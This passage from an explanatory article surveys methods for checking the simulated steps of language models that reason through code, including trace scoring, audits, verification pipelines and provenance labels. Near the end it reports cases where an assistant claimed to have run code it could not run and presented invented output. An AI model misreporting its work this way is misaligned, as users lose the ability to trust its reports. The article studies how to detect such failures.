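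Systems that write their programs in stages fall between these cases. In Recursive Language Models, the main model sees some results before it writes more code, so it can add a call to replace a doubtful value. Since the new call is part of the code, a reader can at least see that the model tried again.

### What the program form is worth

Li and colleagues write that Chain of Code's intermediate steps provide "more interpretability", and they make a similar claim for their robot programs. They do not claim that the method is faithful. Interpretability is a looser term than faithfulness, and they report no experiment that measures it. The guarantee that Lyu and colleagues give for Faithful CoT requires a deterministic solver for the whole second stage, so it does not carry over to Chain of Code.

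Partial faithfulness can still be an improvement over free text. The fruit program splits one broad question into six small judgements, each with a fixed place in the calculation. A reader who thinks that a pepper is a fruit can change one `False` to `True`, let Python finish the run and get 8, which shows exactly how much the disagreement changes the answer. If the reader edited the sentence about the pepper in a free-form chain, the model might still give its old answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests chains in a related way, by inserting errors and measuring their effect on what the model writes next. The effect of editing a value in the program doesn't need to be measured like this, because the code determines it.

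The case against the claim is that a program's form can make an opaque judgement look like a calculation. The name `get_most_similar_movie` suggests a measure of similarity, and its third input suggests that the measure used genres and years, but the model may have used neither. The return type adds to this impression, although it specifies only that the result should be text. Amonkar and colleagues raise a similar concern that programs that print an answer from earlier reasoning look as verifiable as programs that search for one. Neither Li and colleagues nor Cohen and Cohen tested whether people trust an answer more when it comes with a program.

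Both views are right about some programs. The benefit is clearest when each call asks a narrow question and Python combines the answers, as in the fruit program. A reader still has to trust the model's judgement about the pepper, but it is small enough to make independently. In the film program, one call decides the answer, so a reader who prefers *Lamerica* has no intermediate judgement to dispute and can only substitute another choice.

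## Ways to check the simulated lines

A person can check six judgements about fruit, but a program might make thousands about a long text, which is too many to check by hand. Several research groups have therefore developed automated checks. These can show whether a simulated run matches a real one or whether the model skipped a step, but they cannot settle questions such as whether a pepper is a fruit.

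### Comparing a simulated run with a real one

Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, had models simulate programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts, rules and a query. To answer the query, Prolog searches through combinations of facts and rules, going back to try another path when one fails. It can print the search as a trace. The fruit question could become:

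```
item(orange, 1).   item(violin, 1).   item(peach, 2).
item(apple, 1).    item(pepper, 1).   item(plum, 3).
fruit(orange).     fruit(peach).      fruit(apple).     fruit(plum).

query(Total) :- findall(N, (item(X, N), fruit(X)), Counts),
                sum_list(Counts, Total).
```

The query adds up the number of each item that is a fruit. The model classifies a pepper as not a fruit by leaving out the fact `fruit(pepper)`.

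In FLARE, the model writes a plan in English, then a Prolog program, and then a simulated trace of the program's search. It gives its answer last, with the question, plan, program and trace in its context. Because the program does not have to run, the method can also handle questions that are hard to put into working code.

FLARE's effect on accuracy was mixed. With FLARE, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.2% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, compared with 53.2% with Faithful CoT and 43.5% with chain of thought. Guessing should score around 50%, so something other than poor reasoning, such as the answer format, may have lowered the chain-of-thought score. On GSM8K, the model scored 72.7% with FLARE and 85.2% with chain of thought. It did better with FLARE on five of the nine datasets and worse on four.

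#### Scoring the trace

To check the simulations, Arakelyan and colleagues tried to run the programs in Prolog afterwards, and on average 67% of them ran. They compared each real trace with the simulated one using ROUGE-Lsum, a measure designed for evaluating summaries. It works line by line, finding the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. Identical traces score 1.

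Accuracy rose with the score, and the reported correlation was strong. This does not show that careful simulation caused the correct answers, because an easy question may lead to a short search, which is easier to simulate and also more likely to end in the right answer.

The score can also be high when the final answer is wrong, which is the mistake that matters most. If two traces have 40 words each and differ only in the final total, 7 in one and 8 in the other, they share 39 words and score about 0.98. A simulation that considers the items in a different order gets a lower score even if it reaches the right total.

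A perfect score means only that the model simulated what Prolog would have done. If the program contained `fruit(pepper)`, the model's trace and Prolog's would both count the pepper and end in 8. This limit is serious in practice because the programs that ran gave the right answer only 47% of the time. A third of the programs did not run and so have no score, although simulation is most useful for these programs.

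The score also does not show that the answer came from the trace. When the researchers had models answer StrategyQA questions from the plan alone, without a program or a simulated search, two models scored only slightly lower than with the full method (65.5% against 67.0%, and 62.3% against 65.5%), and a third scored higher (75.7% against 70.8%). The models evidently did not need the trace for most of their answers on these questions.

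#### Facts that appear in only one place

Another check compares the program with the simulated trace and does not require the program to run. It looks for two signs of failure:

- **The trace uses a fact that is not in the program.** In the fruit example, the simulated search might use `fruit(pepper)`. Arakelyan and colleagues call this a hallucination. They make an exception for results that the model works out during the search, such as 11 from 5 + 6.
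- **The program contains a fact that the trace never uses.** The search might skip `fruit(plum)`, for example, and return 4. The researchers call this suboptimal reasoning.

Both signs were related to accuracy. Averaged over four models, 4.1% of the relations in the program went unused when the answer was correct and 7.7% when it was wrong. The overlap between the relations in the program and those in the trace was 37.9% for correct answers and 29.3% for wrong ones.

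An overlap of 37.9% is low for correct answers. The models may often have departed from their programs and still reached the right answer. The check requires an exact match, though, so it would treat `fruit(plum)` and `fruit(plums)` as different facts. An unused fact can also be harmless: if the question were whether the person owns any fruit, a correct search could stop at the orange.

### Auditing the steps of a trace

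When a model names each step and lists its inputs and outputs, software can check the trace for missing steps without running anything. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed such checks, which they call audits, in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B to write traces like those of Program Trace Prompting without needing examples in the prompt.

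Their main tests used medical calculations. In one set, the model reads a patient's notes and a list of rules, each of which adds points to a risk score if it applies. For each rule, the model has to find the relevant measurement, convert its units if necessary, decide whether the rule applies and update the score. One audit checks that the model did not skip a rule:

```
rules = the list of rules returned by analyze_input
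steps = all steps in the trace named evaluate_rule
pass if the number of steps equals the number of rules
```

A person writes each audit for a particular task. The results for some of them were:

| Task | What the audit checks | Traces that failed | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The model evaluated every rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | The model looked up data for every rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
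| Rules | The model added up the results correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | The arithmetic is exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

A failed audit on the rules task is a useful warning, because the answer is then much less likely to be right. A pass is weaker evidence, because the audit would flag only about a fifth of the wrong answers, going by the figures in the first row. The model can evaluate every rule and still misread the notes, just as it can call `is_fruit` for every item and still misjudge the pepper.

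Nearly half of the formula traces failed the arithmetic audit, but failing it did not predict a wrong answer. The audit requires exact arithmetic, while the benchmark accepts any answer close enough to the correct one.

Audits can also find faults in traces that reach the correct answer. For example, a model might skip a rule that would have added no points, which leaves the score unchanged. Training that rewards only correct answers would reward this trace too.

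In interleaved execution, Python runs the loops and does the addition, which already prevents some of these faults. These audits are more useful for designs such as CoGEX, in which the model simulates the whole program.

#### Flagging unusual traces

Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that does not need hand-written rules. They reduced each trace to the sequence of its step names and fitted a statistical model to these sequences, without using information about which answers were correct. The model gives a low probability to unusual sequences, such as those with a missing step.

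In one version of this audit, accuracy on the formula task was 97% for the most typical third of the traces and 72% for the least typical third. The difference on the rules task was also about 25 points. A much simpler version, which ignored the order of the steps, did nearly as well, so the useful information may be mostly in which steps a trace contains and how often each one appears. Longer sequences also tend to have lower probabilities, so the audit may partly be identifying longer problems.

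The statistical audit was less reliable with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote its traces from examples in a prompt. On the rules task, the most typical third of its traces was less accurate than the least typical third in all three versions tested, but the difference was not significant. The hand-written audits still worked. Claude's accuracy was 42.5% when it evaluated every rule and 18.3% when it did not.

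This kind of audit rates a trace of ordinary steps as typical even if the trace contains a wrong value, because the audit uses only the name `is_fruit`, not what the model returned.

### Running the calculations and auditing the rest

Audits based on step names leave most of the content unchecked. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, went further by running the calculations in a chain of thought and having a model judge the other steps. Their system works in five stages:

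1. A model answers the question in ordinary language, with its reasoning.
2. Another model reads only the question and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the reasoning, so it cannot leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks.
3. A model translates the reasoning into separate steps, each with a type and a list of the earlier facts or steps it depends on.
4. Software and a model check the steps.
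5. If a check fails, the first model receives a report that names the step and the error, and it tries again. This can happen up to five times.

The type of a step determines the check. A `COMPUTE` step contains an expression, such as `total = 4 + 3`, which the software evaluates and compares with the value in the reasoning. A `DEDUCE` step has to follow one of four schemas:

- modus ponens (if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true)
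- conjunction (if A and B are each true, then "A and B" is true)
- transitivity (if x equals y, and y equals z, then x equals z)
- direct deduction, for anything that does not fit the other three

A model then receives the premises, the schema and the claim, and judges whether the claim follows. `ASSUME` steps bring in facts from the question, and the model checks that these match the question. A final `CONCLUDE` step gives the answer, and the model checks that it follows from the earlier claims. Software also checks that no step relies on a later one.

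A deduction for the fruit question might use the premises "a pepper is a vegetable" and "a vegetable is not a fruit". The conclusion that a pepper is not a fruit follows from these, so the step should pass an audit of the deduction even if a botanist would reject the premises.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on competition maths (AIME 2025), planning a robot's route on a grid (LLM-BabyBench), and working out family relationships from stories (CLUTRR). The table gives the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. Chain-of-Verification is an older method in which a model checks its answer by asking itself questions.

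| Method | Maths | Route planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 83.3% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| VeryTrace | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

On the maths test, the gain over chain of thought is only two problems out of 30. The improvement in route planning is much more convincing. Llama-3.3-70B also improved on all three tests, including from 3.3% to 26.7% on maths. But Qwen did the translation and auditing for Llama, so some of that gain may come from the stronger model's feedback.

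The family questions are the closest to semantic lines. On these, the software ran only 2.8% of the computed steps and 0.8% of the constraint checks, and the model judged the rest. On maths, the software ran 80.7% of the computed steps. VeryTrace did no better than Chain-of-Verification on the family questions, so its fixed schemas had no clear advantage there.

The researchers also replaced the software checks with model audits. Accuracy on maths fell to 83.3%, the same as plain chain of thought. On the hardest route-planning problems it fell from 82% to 77%, and on family questions from 69.4% to 67.9%. Giving one model the question and the reasoning together, instead of extracting the facts first, lowered the scores on maths and planning but slightly raised the score on family questions.

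The audits can be wrong. In a separate test on solutions to grade-school maths problems, the system accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Much of the arithmetic in those problems can be checked by software, so the error rates could well be higher for semantic judgements. VeryTrace can also miss an error because it checks a translation of the reasoning, and the translator can unintentionally correct a mistake.

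The amount of computation required is another limit. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each repair requires another answer, extraction, translation and set of checks.

### Checks on a single call

A programmer can also test the simulated calls directly. The following checks need no training or special trace format, but most require more calls to the model.

#### Pass only the stated arguments

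Sending only the stated arguments, as the explicit `is_fruit` function does, requires no extra calls and shortens each prompt, but it may leave out context the model needs.

The program can test whether context affects a simulated call by making the call twice, once with the full context and once without it. This is a simple form of Cohen and Cohen's test for modular steps. If the answers differ consistently, the context affected the result, but the comparison doesn't show which answer is right. A single pair of matching `False` answers is weak evidence that the context had no effect, because answers from a function with only two possible values will often match by chance.

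#### Repeat the call

Repeating a call can reveal judgements that the model makes inconsistently. If errors are independent, then at the sarcasm example's 5% error rate, two calls about the same sentence will disagree 9.5% of the time and both be wrong 0.25% of the time. Checking 20 sentences this way would take 20 extra calls and find about two disagreements to look into. Like a majority vote, this check misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

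To save calls on the medical rules task, Leng and colleagues generated more traces only for questions that seemed risky because their first traces looked unusual, then took a majority vote. This needed less computation than repeating every question equally often and was about as accurate. But it was not significantly more accurate than a single trace generated without randomness. The researchers suggest the model could not solve many of the flagged questions however often it tried.

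#### Replace the returned value

Changing a value and running the rest of the program shows whether the answer depends on that value. This requires no model calls when Python runs all the later lines. In the fruit program, where the answer is 7, reversing any one judgement changes the answer. It becomes 6 for the orange or the apple, 5 for the peaches, 8 for the violin or the pepper, and 4 for the plums, which is the largest change.

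In other programs, many judgements don't affect the result on their own. If the model judges ten sentences in an essay to be sarcastic and the program only checks for at least three, reversing any one judgement leaves the result unchanged, so a person checking the program could concentrate on other lines. But testing one value at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Six yes-or-no judgements have 64 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

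Reruns need care if the program acts on the world. Rerunning the composting program would move the robot's arm again, so the test would have to use recorded results instead.

Replacing a value also tests whether the model uses that value when it simulates a later line. In the program that finds a holiday 314 days after Valentine's Day, a tester could change `day1` from 14 February to 22 February 2024. Python would calculate `day2` as 1 January 2025. If the model still answered "Christmas Eve", it would be answering from the original question instead of from `day2`. This test requires one extra model call, or more if several later lines need simulating.

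A model may also fail to use a value because it loses track of it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) tested this with prompts that gave one key the value "apple" and another the value "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first value. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 prompts right. When the researchers repeated the correct value at intervals in the filler, the model got 399 right.

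The model often still held the correct value when it gave a wrong one. In a test with 256 tokens of filler, a simple classifier trained to read the correct value from the model's internal activity succeeded in 74% of these cases, compared with about 2% by chance. These were artificial tasks for small models, so the failure rates may not apply to larger models or ordinary programs. But Chain of Code's history also grows with every line. Python holds the exact value of each variable, so the software could print the values a line needs just before the model simulates it, with almost no extra computation.

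Karim and colleagues also measured how often a model answers correctly after they replace only the evidence in the prompt with "REDACTED". The same could be done with `day2`. If the model still gave the correct holiday without the date, it must have found or guessed the answer some other way. The marker itself could affect the model, so the researchers suggest trying several ways of removing the evidence.

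#### Split a large call

A call such as `get_most_similar_movie` hides nearly all of its reasoning. A programmer could instead have the model rate each of the four options for similarity of genre, tone and fame, and let Python combine the ratings. This takes 12 calls instead of one, but a reader could see whether *The Lion King* was chosen because of its fame and could change how much fame counts.

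More calls give the model more chances to make an error, though many errors would not change the winner. Splitting also forces the programmer to choose the criteria and their weights. If people judge similarity between films as a whole, adding up three ratings could lead to a worse choice, even though the choice would be easy to explain.

### Recording where values came from

Before checking a value, a reader needs to know whether Python computed it or a model predicted it. Chain of Code's software already has this information and could store a label with each value without extra calls.

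Two labels are not enough, because Python often computes new values from predicted ones. For the date program, a useful record would be:

| Variable | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| `day1` | 14 February 2024 | Predicted by the model |
| `day2` | 24 December 2024 | Computed by Python from a predicted value |
| `answer` | Christmas Eve | Predicted by the model |

The label also has to follow branches. When the model returns `False` for the pepper, Python skips the line that would change `num_fruits`. The total depends on that prediction even though no predicted number enters it, so a record that tracked only the values on each line would miss the dependence.

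The software could also record why Python failed. This would distinguish expected failures, such as an undefined `is_fruit`, from likely bugs, such as the missing entry for `objects["peach"]`. It could use a separate label for answers that the model gave directly after an irrecoverable error.

The software has to supply the labels because a model's own account of what it ran can be false. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a service that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not run code. When one user asked for the result of a program, the assistant claimed to have run it and gave plausible but invented output.

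Another user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a Python script, followed by a block labelled as its output, with two sets of numbers. Both sets added up to 389, so checking only the sums would not have revealed an error, but they included 6 and 14, which were not in the user's list. A script that searched only the list would not have produced those numbers.

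The researchers found 84 conversations in which a user seemed to expect the assistant to run code. In 35.7% of them, the assistant said at some point that it could not do something the user had asked. This is probably an underestimate, because their automatic search looked only for certain phrases. These assistants are now old, and many current ones can run code. A single conversation may therefore contain both real and predicted output, which makes it more useful to record where each output came from.

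O'Brien and colleagues recommend using parts of the interface outside the conversation, such as icons, to show what an assistant can do. They add that it may be more important to show which expected features are missing. A program's trace could likewise mark every predicted value in a way that the model's text cannot alter.

Labels do not show whether a value is correct, and people may still trust a computed result too much. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing a spreadsheet produce values made users more confident in it, even without any sign that the values were right. A total of 8 in the fruit program could have the same effect, although Python computed it correctly from a wrong judgement. Its label should therefore link to the six predictions behind it, so that a reader can find the one about the pepper.
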